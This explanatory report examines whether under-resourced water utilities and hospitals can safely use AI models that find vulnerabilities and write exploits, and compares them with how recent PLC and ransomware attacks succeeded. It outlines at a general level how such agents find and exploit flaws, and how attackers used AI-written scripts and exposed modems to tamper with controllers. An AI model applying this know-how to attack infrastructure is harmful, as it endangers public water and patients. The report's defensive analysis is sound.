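# Can under-resourced utilities and hospitals safely use offensive-grade AI security tools?

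## What the tools do and what a small operator would be taking on

An offensive-grade AI security tool is an AI model, with the software around it, that can find unknown vulnerabilities in computer systems and build working exploits for them. A vulnerability is a weakness in software, equipment or its settings that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a method of using it. For decades, companies have paid human specialists to look for vulnerabilities. In 2026 AI models began to do this work on a large scale, and their developers began offering the models to defenders, hoping that the people who run a system will find its vulnerabilities before attackers do.

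Water systems, power utilities and hospitals are among the intended users. A US executive order of June 2, 2026 calls on federal agencies to help critical infrastructure get AI security tools, and S&P Global reports that the order covers rural hospitals and local utilities. Many of these operators are under-resourced, meaning that few or none of their staff work mainly on computer security. For them, safe use would mean running such a tool and acting on its results without causing an outage, leaking a list of their own weaknesses or creating an ever-growing backlog of repairs.

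### How a model finds a vulnerability

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the fullest public account of the method. The researchers put a program and its source code, the readable text it is built from, in a sealed computing environment with no internet connection. They then start an agent, an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps on its own, and ask it to find a security vulnerability. Because a large program can have thousands of files, the model first rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines fixed values gets a 1, while a file that takes in raw data from the internet gets a 5. Separate copies of the agent then work on separate files, starting with the highest rated.

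Each copy works in a loop, reading the code, guessing what could go wrong, and running the program to test the guess. According to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used the same model, the model writes code meant to trigger the suspected flaw, runs it in a scratch environment and, if nothing happens, uses the result to revise its guess. The run ends with either a statement that there is no flaw or a report that includes steps for reproducing the problem and a small exploit as proof. A fresh copy of the model then checks whether the reported flaw is real and whether it matters. Many users also have the model write a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw.

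A vulnerability Anthropic found in FFmpeg, a widely used library for reading video files, gives an idea of the reasoning. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each small block of the picture. An entry in the table cannot go above 65,535, and the programmers had used 65,535 to mean that no slice owned the block. This never caused trouble with ordinary video, which has a handful of slices per frame, but nothing capped the number of slices. If somebody builds a frame with 65,536 of them (the numbering starts at zero), a real slice gets the number that means "none". FFmpeg then treats a block that does not exist as a real one, writes outside its own memory and crashes. The vulnerability dated from 2010, and had been missed by human reviewers and by fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of random files and watch for crashes. Carlini and colleagues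 did not rate it critical, because they thought an attacker would struggle to turn the crash into anything worse.

Models can do this outside Anthropic's laboratory too. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, ran a similar sequence with generally available models on web applications, Windows drivers, the core of the Linux operating system and firmware, the software built into a device. They had no source code for one closed Apple driver, so the model worked from code that software had reconstructed from the finished program. Their agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, a model older than Mythos Preview, traced a four-year-old Linux flaw to its cause within hours. It then spent two days failing to get past one of the system's defences, until a human expert found a way to delay the step that kept stopping the attack. By November, models could do much more.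 Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI's researchers used a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux core, 588 of them previously unknown.

An ordinary vulnerability scanner is much simpler. It sends messages to each device on a network, identifies the product and version from the replies, and looks that version up in a catalogue of published flaws. The catalogue is large (Bajaj and colleagues count 48,244 new entries in 2025), but the scanner cannot report a flaw that nobody has recorded. It is cheap and predictable, though, because it sends roughly the same messages every time and an engineer can find out beforehand what they are. An agent chooses each step based on what it has just found, so two runs on the same target may differ. Carlini and colleagues ran theirs about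 a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for just under $20,000 in all. The run that found the most serious flaw, which was 27 years old, cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

### How the models reached defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its ability to write exploits. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair widely used software before other models caught up. Working from the same flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic had not trained the model to write exploits, and the skill came with general improvements in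 coding and reasoning. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training left the model running overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users in the same month, followed by GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber on November 5. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, some of them in power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5 for general use (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted defenders. Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5.

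In December 2026, a defender who passes the developers' checks can choose from several models. Security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI began with a small group of GPT-6 Cyber users and planned to extend the model within weeks to every customer in the offensive tier of Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, adds that critical infrastructure defenders have their own group within that tier. Shao reports that Google offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on cyber work. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI also commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services.

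Vetting slows attackers only while nobody else has a comparable model. Crosley's *Project Glasswing* notes that by September 2026 Anthropic had tested a model that anyone can download and found its success rate close to Mythos Preview's on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. The downloadable model succeeded 50 times in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. By that one measure, the April restriction gave defenders about five months.

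### The equipment in a plant and a hospital

A water utility has ordinary office computers for email and billing. It also has operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. The core of OT is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly controls equipment. A PLC at a water tank runs a short program many times a second that reads the water level from a sensor and starts a pump when the level drops too low. Another may set the chlorine dose. Staff monitor and adjust the equipment from a screen in the control room, and sometimes from a laptop at home.

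Mark Peters, the chief executive of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, says in an interview republished by MITRE (2026) that these systems "were built for reliability, not cybersecurity", and that connecting them to modern networks brings new risks. Many older PLCs execute any correctly formed command they receive without requiring a password. That was tolerable on an isolated network, but it is much less so once somebody has added a modem so that a technician can check the pumps remotely.

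Hospitals have a similar layer of machines. Infusion pumps, patient monitors, laboratory analysers and imaging scanners are now on the network because they send results to the patient's record or take orders from it. Some of them run a version of Windows that Microsoft stopped updating years ago. A scanner with outdated software still takes good pictures, and replacing it would cost far more than replacing a desktop.

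Utilities and hospitals often aren't free to change the software on their own equipment. PLC firmware comes from the manufacturer, and a contractor has usually written the program that runs on it, so a utility that alters either may lose its support contract and any assurance that the pumps will work properly. A medical device manufacturer tests its product as a whole, so a hospital that installs an update the manufacturer hasn't approved ends up with a device that nobody has tested. Even an approved update may have to wait for a planned shutdown or a day without patients. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) makes the general point that patching OT devices is harder than patching ordinary software. When no update exists, the operator has to leave the flaw in place and use a compensating control, which is another form of protection, such as disconnecting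 the device from the internet.

WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, raised concerns about this old equipment on April 16. Its *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) told members that the model changes the speed and scale of threats they already faced, and pointed to a notable risk for sectors that rely heavily on legacy OT. Anthropic does not promise that its models can remove that risk. In an October post quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, the company wrote, "Critical infrastructure is hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix."

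### Vendors' uses and operators' uses

Most small operators write no software. A town's water utility buys its PLCs from one company, its billing program from another and its firewall from a third, and it doesn't have the source code for any of them. Source-code analysis, which produced nearly all of the famous results, therefore mainly helps vendors. The utility benefits after the vendor releases a fix and someone installs it.

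Anthropic has largely arranged its programmes this way. Many of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June are vendors whose code many others rely on. In October Anthropic started a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, whose founding partners include security firms such as Dragos and Nozomi Networks and the PLC manufacturer Rockwell Automation (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*). The partners look for vulnerabilities in their customers' systems with models and on-site engineers from Anthropic.

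The models' results on browsers may not carry over to vendors' OT and medical software. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued in April that a language model works best on material like its training data, which is full of popular open-source code, and that Mythos Preview was probably weakest on industrial control systems and medical device firmware. Dragos, which specialises in OT security, likewise says that developers have built and tested most AI bug-finding on ordinary IT systems. However, Bajaj and colleagues report that their method worked on firmware, among other targets, with models no stronger than those of the spring, and later models are much better. Schneier and Lie also expected that an attacker who knows the equipment could supply what the model lacks. A utility should probably assume that its PLCs contain flaws a model can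 find, but not that it could find them by running a model itself.

What is left for the operator is work on its own network, and there are four main uses.

| Use | What the tool works on | Contact with live equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing settings | Saved copies of firewall rules, user accounts and remote-access settings | None, if staff export the files first |
| Finding exposed devices | The operator's public internet addresses and its equipment list | Some: the tool sends messages to see what answers |
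| Testing networks | The running network, which the agent tries to break into as an attacker would | Direct |
| Reading logs | Records of logins, connections and alarms | None, if the tool reads copies |

In a small utility, the tools would often find ordinary weaknesses that an attacker could use without a new exploit, such as a firewall rule that lets the whole internet reach the control room, a former contractor's account that still works, or a PLC reachable at a public IP address.

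The distinction also determines how much offensive ability the operator needs. OpenAI divides Daybreak into a defensive tier, Blue, and an offensive tier, Red, and recommends that most defenders start with Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results on a set of requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining several exploits together or getting round a login. The August Red model completed 95.0% of them, and the general model with Blue access completed 2.0%. An operator needs this ability only when trying to break into the running network, not when reading logs or reviewing settings. OpenAI gives attack tests on live systems as an example of what the Blue model will refuse.

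OpenAI advises customers to run security work in controlled environments with no access to sensitive production systems. This is also easier for software vendors than for utilities. A vendor can copy its program into a sealed environment and let the agent crash it repeatedly. A utility can copy its settings and logs but not its pumps, and few small utilities own a spare set of controllers to practise on.

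Findings are also harder to confirm. Anthropic's team concentrated on memory-handling errors, which a standard checking tool confirms by catching the crash. With that check, the team had seen no false alarms in FFmpeg. Schneier and Lie objected that Anthropic had not published the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output, and that objection matters most where no such check exists. If the tool reports that an outside contractor can log in to the plant at night, that may be a serious hole, or it may be the only way to restart a failed pump before morning. No automatic test can tell which, and the person who can is often the one who runs the plant.

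### Outage, leak and backlog

Adoption can fail because of an outage, a leak or an unmanageable backlog, and a vendor's experience with the tools is a poor guide to any of these risks.

Both testing and repairs can cause outages. Some old PLCs and medical devices freeze when they receive an unexpected message, and an agent searching for flaws may send many. A repair can do the same damage more slowly, for example by closing a firewall connection that looks unused but carries readings from the chlorine controller. The operator also cannot trust a model's patch without checking it. The Hacker News (2026) cites research in which capable models sometimes failed to close a flaw completely or introduced new ones. Sabin found it unclear how the partners in Anthropic's infrastructure programme would test and install fixes without disrupting the utilities they serve.

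A leak matters because a good report gives an attacker the weak point, the steps for reaching it and often a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of more than 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found because nobody had fixed them yet. For some, they published only a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, so that they could later show they already had it. A utility's findings need similar secrecy, possibly for years, because a PLC can go that long without an update. The tool's inputs are sensitive too, such as network diagrams, firewall rules and, in a hospital, perhaps logs containing patients' names. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the operator has to send all of this off-site before getting any findings.

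A backlog is perhaps the most likely failure, though the least dramatic. A finding is a reported weakness that no one has yet confirmed is real and important, and a model produces findings much faster than people can deal with them. Large software companies have had this problem. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and in October Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

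If a small operator's first run produces B findings, later runs add *a* new ones each month, and staff can check and repair *c* a month, the backlog after *n* months is B + (*a* − *c*)*n*. Suppose a hospital starts with 60 findings and can handle five a month. With no new findings, it needs a year to clear them. With three new ones a month it needs two and a half years, and with five or more it never finishes. The gap between *a* and *c* determines whether the backlog shrinks and how fast. A better model raises *a*, but it raises *c* only to the extent that it also helps with checking and repair. It cannot make a vendor's update arrive sooner or approve a plant shutdown.

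A backlog also makes the other failures more likely. Staff with 60 open findings are under pressure to install changes without testing them, and an untested change can stop a pump. A stolen copy of the list also stays useful to the thief for as long as the findings are open.

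## Comparing the tool with how small operators are attacked

For an operator that can repair only a few things a month, the best guide to choosing them is how attackers have been getting in. For each recent incident, one can ask whether a model that finds vulnerabilities would have prevented it, and whether something cheaper would have. The answers depend largely on the kind of weakness involved, because the models are best known for finding errors in code, and a controller that accepts commands from anyone on the internet may have no such errors.

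### The 2026 attacks on water systems

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, seven US agencies, including the FBI and CISA, published an urgent warning about PLCs titled *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (AA26-097A). (CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps civilian operators protect their computers.) A group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting PLCs at water systems, energy companies and local governments since at least March. The April version covered controllers made by Rockwell Automation, and a July 22 update added those made by Schneider Electric and Siemens.

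The method was simple. The attackers used rented servers to run the manufacturers' own programming software, which plant engineers also use, and connected over the internet to badly configured PLCs. They copied the project file, which holds the controller's program, and then changed or deleted parts of it. At one victim, the FBI found a file that left the normal program in place but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. Some changes also switched off alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without the staff knowing.

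According to the FBI, CISA and others, a group tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard had carried out a similar campaign from November 2023, compromising at least 75 devices made by another manufacturer, Unitronics. One victim was the water plant in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where the attackers put anti-Israel messages on the screens. The plant's PLC was open to the internet, and its control screen still had the factory default password.

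The larger wave came in the last week of July 2026. *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’* (Vicens, 2026) reported that attackers had targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on July 26 and 27. Michigan then reported attacks on nine systems, all of which were operating safely, according to AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). By July 30 the FBI had reports from at least seven states. A week later, CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* gave the higher count in its title, citing unnamed sources, and CISA confirmed that number in August. CISA also said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports this as a count of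 utilities, but most of the systems were PLCs and one utility can own several, so the number of utilities may be lower.

The fullest official account of the July method is *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees drinking water. The attackers reached two older Rockwell models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, and changed their network addresses and passwords. Changing the address cuts the controller off from the control room, because the monitoring software keeps requesting readings from the old address. The new password then prevents the utility's technician from correcting the settings. Rockwell Automation notes that some of the controllers had no password before the attackers set one. At least one organisation also found altered programs, after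 staff noticed that the logic at several sites no longer matched.

The effects reported to the FBI included flooding and loss of pressure. When pressure in a water main drops, untreated groundwater can seep in through leaks, so officials may tell residents to boil their tap water. CISA (2026) attributed boil-water notices and sustained manual operation to the attacks. Minnesota's IT agency knew of no city asking residents to change how they used water, but Clayton County, near Atlanta, issued a brief boil-water advisory after a pump station failed overnight.

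An operator in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, arrived on a Monday morning to find that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that crews took the plant offline, supplied the town from a storage tank, and had the water flowing again within a couple of hours by working the pump by hand. The FBI and EPA found that the damage elsewhere depended on similar factors, such as whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

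CISA said in August that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld. That is hard to reconcile with its own July 30 notice, unless CISA counts as significant only disruptions much larger than a town losing pressure for a morning. The disruptions were mostly short and local, but unusually numerous. Rob Lee, chief executive of Dragos, told McLaughlin he could not recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once.

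### How cellular modems exposed the controllers

Water towers and sewage lift stations (pumps that raise wastewater) often stand miles from the plant, with no cable running to them. Utilities can connect them cheaply with a cellular modem, which has its own SIM card like a mobile phone. If the phone company gives the modem a public internet address and the modem forwards all incoming traffic to the PLC, there is no firewall between the PLC and the internet. Search engines such as Shodan and Censys list these exposed devices, so an attacker can find one without having heard of the town it serves.

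Many controllers are still connected this way. Forescout, a security company, searched Shodan on August 3 and found 4,407 Rockwell controllers open to the internet, 65% of them in the United States. More than 70% of the American ones were on cellular networks. The worldwide count was 7,814 in March 2020, so owners have been taking controllers offline, though slowly. In Plymouth, Minnesota, the affected equipment was two water towers and 14 lift stations, all on cellular networks.

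The modems are also easy to overlook. CISA warned that operators, vendors or contractors may have installed them without documenting them, and that routine scans may leave them out. A utility usually scans the addresses it knows it owns, but a modem's address comes from the phone company. An AI agent told to look for exposed devices on the utility's address list will also miss a modem that isn't listed. Staff might find it sooner by checking the phone bill for an unexplained SIM card or by visiting the lift station.

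Contractors can repeat the same mistake across many towns. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups and suggested that third parties had provided them, which would let an attacker who succeeded once repeat the attack elsewhere. Many small and medium-sized utilities leave their security settings to contractors, some of whom use default or weak passwords, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026).

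A vulnerability-finding model probably would not have stopped the July wave. Forescout found no confirmation that the attackers had exploited any catalogued software flaw, and judged that they could have caused all the publicly described effects without one. Sai Molige, who manages threat hunting at Forescout, told CyberScoop that the speed and scale looked more like mass scanning than the use of unknown flaws. However, Braham reported that the attackers had used malware over a wireless connection, which doesn't quite match the rest of the evidence, and no public technical account explains it.

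A model could have helped more modestly by reading exported modem and firewall settings and identifying that the PLC was open to the internet. It could perhaps also have compared the program running on a controller with a saved copy and found a missing alarm, although manufacturers already sell software that does this.

### What officials know about the attackers

The agencies behind AA26-097A attribute the spring campaign to an Iranian-affiliated group. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that nobody had formally attributed the July attacks by late August. The FBI and EPA did not name an attacker in their July notice. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in early August that US intelligence officials thought Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a definitive conclusion. President Trump dismissed the idea and blamed the state's government,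 while Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, blamed Iran. An unnamed expert told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the activity to the Revolutionary Guard, but no group had claimed it.

The circumstantial case for Iranian involvement in the July attacks is fairly strong. The United States was at war with Iran, and CISA had updated its warning about Iranian attacks on PLCs only days earlier. But the July attackers mainly changed addresses and passwords, which takes less knowledge of a plant than the tampering with safety logic described in AA26-097A. Forescout also points out that nobody has confirmed a link between the two campaigns.

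Whether the attacker is a vandal or a state at war makes little difference to a small utility's first repair, since a controller on the open internet is exposed to everyone. It matters more afterward, because a vandal may lose interest after a week of headlines, while a state at war has reasons to come back with better methods and spend money on them.

### AI-written scripts and a British power plant

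In August, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and others warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026, AA26-231A) that attackers were already using AI to write scripts for getting into Siemens controllers and disguising these scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The energy and water sectors were among the most targeted.

The scripts used public information, known vulnerabilities and weak or default logins, and the attackers chose PLCs that were exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks. NSA, CISA and others judged that the attackers were probably studying the targets and preparing for later disruption. They reported no outages caused by the scripts, but were concerned that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build such tools. Attackers once had to buy a controller or study its manuals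 at length. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) likewise cites experts who describe AI as a faster and cheaper way to exploit existing weaknesses.

A utility that ran an offensive-grade tool against its own Siemens controllers would learn little that it could not get from the manufacturer's published security notices. The agencies recommend listing the controllers, blocking access to them from the internet, and installing updates after testing them. An AI model might help with the listing or with matching version numbers to known flaws, though an ordinary scanner also does the matching.

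Much less is public about an attack in Britain. Sabin relays a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers broke into a UK power plant at about the time the American water attacks began, shutting it down for four days without affecting the wider power supply. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks had "medium confidence" that the same attacker was behind the British and American incidents, but said the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown. The case is evidence of what is at stake, but we can't tell whether an AI tool would have helped without knowing how the hackers got in.

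### How attackers enter hospitals

Hospitals mostly face criminals who want money. These criminals usually use ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays, and many gangs also steal the files and threaten to publish them. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report 2024* (2025) lists 238 ransomware attacks and 206 data breaches in healthcare for 2024, a higher combined total than in any other critical infrastructure sector. The US health department's public list for that year includes more than 700 healthcare breaches that each affected at least 500 people. One of them, at the payment processor Change Healthcare, exposed the data of about 193 million people.

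Software flaws play a bigger part in attacks on hospitals than in the water attacks. Sophos (2025) surveyed 292 healthcare providers that had suffered a ransomware attack for *The State of Ransomware in Healthcare 2025*. A third of them named an exploited vulnerability as the technical cause, making it the most common one, ahead of stolen passwords, which had led in the two previous years. The exact share is uncertain because Sophos sells security products and a hospital that has just lost its systems may not always know how the intruder got in. Even so, hospitals seem to have more to gain than water utilities from finding flaws early.

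Attackers often exploit flaws that the hospital could have known about. In February 2023 the BlackCat gang broke into Lehigh Valley Health Network, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, through a known flaw that the network had not patched. The gang stole data on about 134,000 patients and employees. When the network refused to pay, the gang published photographs of cancer patients undressed for treatment, and the network later agreed to a $65 million settlement with the victims. An ordinary scanner can report a known flaw like this one. A more capable model might have explained why it was more urgent than the others on the list, but somebody would still have had to install the patch.

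The attackers who breached Change Healthcare in 2024 used a stolen password to log in to a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, the chief executive of its parent company told Congress. They did not need a software flaw for that first step. The portal belonged to a supplier, so the thousands of hospitals and clinics that lost their payment system could not have found the problem by testing their own networks.

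### What happens to patients when systems go down

The case for quick action is stronger in hospitals because outages can kill. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, matched a list of ransomware attacks on US hospitals with records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. They found that the death rate among patients already in the hospital when an attack began rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. They estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients. They studied patients admitted before the attack because a hospital under attack sends new patients elsewhere and may keep only the sickest, which would distort the results. The estimate is rough because few patients were already in the hospital when an attack began.

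A ransomware attack can also disrupt neighbouring hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff and colleagues, 2023) studied two San Diego emergency departments that were not attacked themselves, while ransomware disrupted a nearby hospital group for a month in 2021. Ambulance arrivals at the two departments rose by about a third compared with the four weeks before the attack, and the median wait rose from 21 minutes to 31. The study measured crowding and delay, so it does not show how many patients were harmed.

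A 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals, delayed results for months. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors.

Clinicians lose access to the same records and test results whether a criminal or a careless security test takes a hospital's system down. Patients are therefore no better off if an AI tool prevents one attack but causes an outage of similar length.

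### Whether basic measures should come first

Many security specialists conclude from this record that small operators should start with basic measures. After the July attacks, CISA asked utilities to take their PLCs off the internet, change default passwords and allow remote access only from known computers. It also recommended keeping a clean backup of each controller's program, because the attackers had locked some owners out. The FBI and EPA added a free measure available on many controllers, turning a physical switch to the "run" position, which prevents remote changes to the program. Staff should check the program first, since the switch would also lock in any change an attacker had already made.

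The best reason for this order is that some basic measures also protect against flaws nobody has found. Suppose a MicroLogix has ten unknown vulnerabilities. If a utility finds one with an AI tool and gets it repaired, nine remain. Putting the controller behind a secure gateway means an outside attacker must get through the gateway before reaching any of the ten. In many cases no repair is coming anyway. Forescout notes that Rockwell discontinued the MicroLogix 1100 in 2022 and that owners should expect no more patches.

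Basic measures also suit short-staffed operators. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that small utilities with exposed controllers and default passwords are "very low-hanging fruit". A utility with one such controller knows where to begin without a list of 60 findings. Basic work can be slow, because somebody has to find every modem and may have to pay a contractor to replace it, but each finished job removes a way in that attackers are known to use.

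The public record may make this argument look stronger than it is. Disruptive attacks like those in July are noticed because a pump stops, but a careful intruder may stay hidden. McLaughlin recounts that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group US officials have warned about for years, has hidden inside American infrastructure for long periods, apparently to be able to disrupt it in a conflict. If such attackers use unknown flaws more often, publicly reported incidents will understate how much those flaws matter.

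The main objection to "basics first" is that attackers are getting the same models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If the gap holds, attackers without vetted access could have abilities similar to those of November's GPT-6 Cyber by May or June 2027, and a state may have them sooner. An attacker who knows little about PLCs or infusion pumps might then be able to find new flaws in them, so it would be less reassuring that most past attacks didn't require new flaws.

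This reply is right about the trend, but it doesn't change which work should come first. Attackers with better models will also find exposed controllers and guess default passwords faster, and the Siemens scripts suggest that AI is already helping them do this. Dana Simberkoff of the software company AvePoint told SecureWorld that "AI increases the urgency, but the vulnerabilities were already there." An open modem becomes more dangerous as attackers improve, which is a reason to close it sooner.

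Once an operator has done the basic work, the systems it still exposes to the internet are mostly ones meant to be there, such as the gateway that now protects the PLCs or the portal that a hospital's doctors use from home. A new flaw in one of these could let an attacker past all the other measures, and models are well suited to finding such flaws. Finding them is mainly the vendor's job, though, and the operator's is to install the patch quickly. The operator may still want an AI test of its own network, because no vendor will look for a chain of small mistakes in the operator's settings.

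### The cost of waiting

The order of work matters because whichever weakness is handled second stays open longer. Suppose a utility has a 6% chance each year of an attack through an exposed controller and a 1% chance of one through an unpublished flaw. These numbers are only illustrative, as nobody has measured either for small utilities. Leaving the controller exposed for another six months adds about 3 percentage points of risk, while delaying an AI tool for the same period adds at most half a point, and less if the tool would have missed the flaw or the utility could not have repaired it.

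If downloadable models make attacks through unknown flaws five times as common, waiting six months for the tool adds at most 2.5 points, nearly as much as leaving the controller exposed. The disagreement about priorities is therefore partly about how quickly such attacks will increase and partly about how many of the tool's findings the operator could act on. A utility loses more by waiting if it has already secured its controllers and can repair the flaws the tool finds.

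Waiting for AI access before fixing known problems is harder to justify. A town that needs a year to approve a new budget could spend that year applying for a programme while its lift stations remain reachable from the internet. In the meantime, it can change passwords, trace its modems, and have a general-purpose model review copies of its firewall settings without connecting an agent to the pump controls.

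The table shows how the attackers got in and what would probably have stopped them. "AI tool" means a tool that looks for software flaws, unless the entry mentions another use.

| Case | Way in | Would an AI tool have helped? | Simpler measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitronics controllers, from 2023 | Exposed devices; a default password at Aliquippa | Very little | Change the password and take the device off the internet |
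| PLC tampering, spring 2026 (AA26-097A) | Exposed, badly configured PLCs | Probably not, though a model might spot altered programs afterwards | Put the PLC behind a gateway and set its switch to "run" |
| Water attacks, July 2026 | Exposed PLCs, often on cellular modems, with weak or no passwords | Only by reviewing settings, and only if staff knew about the modem | Trace every modem, set passwords and practise manual operation |
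| Siemens scripts, August 2026 (AA26-231A) | Exposed PLCs with known flaws or weak logins | Little, because the flaws were already public | Block internet access and install tested updates |
| UK power plant, summer 2026 | Not public | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lehigh Valley Health Network, 2023 | Known, unpatched flaw | Perhaps in deciding what to patch first | Run an ordinary scanner and install the patch |
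| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Stolen password on a remote-access portal | Perhaps, if the supplier had used it to review login settings | Require a second proof of identity |

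## Counting the staff, equipment records and monitoring in place

Once an operator has dealt with its exposed controllers and default passwords, its readiness for an offensive-grade tool depends mainly on whether someone can stop a test, knows what is on the network, can restore a failed controller, and has time to fix what the tool finds. The model itself matters little. Surveys and inspections give a rough idea of how many operators could meet these conditions, but they cover the smallest operators least.

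### How many operators there are

The United States has nearly 144,000 public water systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). Most serve places like campgrounds and schools that have their own supply. About 49,500 are community water systems, which serve the same residents all year, and 81% of those are small, serving 3,300 people or fewer. These roughly 40,000 small utilities together supply 7% of the people on community systems, or fewer than 600 people each on average. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony for Congress's audit office, gives a higher count of more than 153,000 drinking water systems, plus another 16,500 for wastewater.

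The law requires community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, write an emergency plan, and certify both to EPA. For smaller systems this is voluntary. In March 2023 EPA told states to check the security of OT during their routine inspections of water systems, but withdrew the requirement that October after a legal challenge. Hinchman told Congress that EPA has since identified the lack of risk-assessment requirements for small drinking water systems and for wastewater systems as a critical gap.

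There are fewer hospitals and power companies than water utilities. Health-ISAC's *Rural Hospitals Turn to Threat Intelligence Networks to Strengthen Cybersecurity Defenses* puts the number of rural hospitals at more than 2,000. There are roughly 900 electric cooperatives, which are owned by their customers. Unlike water, electricity has mandatory security standards, but these apply to the network that carries power across regions. Most of them may not apply to a cooperative that only delivers power to local homes.

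### Staff and money

*Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale* (Tisdale, 2026), by a former White House security official, reports that in most rural water systems one person does nearly every job, from treating the water to checking meters and taking customers' calls. Some have a part-time helper. Hiring a security specialist is hard even for systems that have the money, because rural security jobs take about 70% longer to fill than other IT jobs. Tisdale also cites a figure that 57% of rural water operators plan to retire within ten years, and they will take much of the knowledge of how their plants work with them.

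The fullest national figures date from April 2021, when industry associations surveyed 606 utilities for the Water Sector Coordinating Council's *Water and Wastewater Systems Cybersecurity 2021 State of the Sector* (2021). About 71% had the equivalent of zero to two full-time staff on IT security, and 73% had the same for operational technology (OT) security. The council grouped utilities that had no security staff with those that had up to two, a difference that matters a lot to a small operator. Some 38% spent less than 1% of their budget on IT security, and 45% spent that little on OT security. For a utility with a budget of $500,000, 1% is $5,000, which might pay a specialist for a few weeks.

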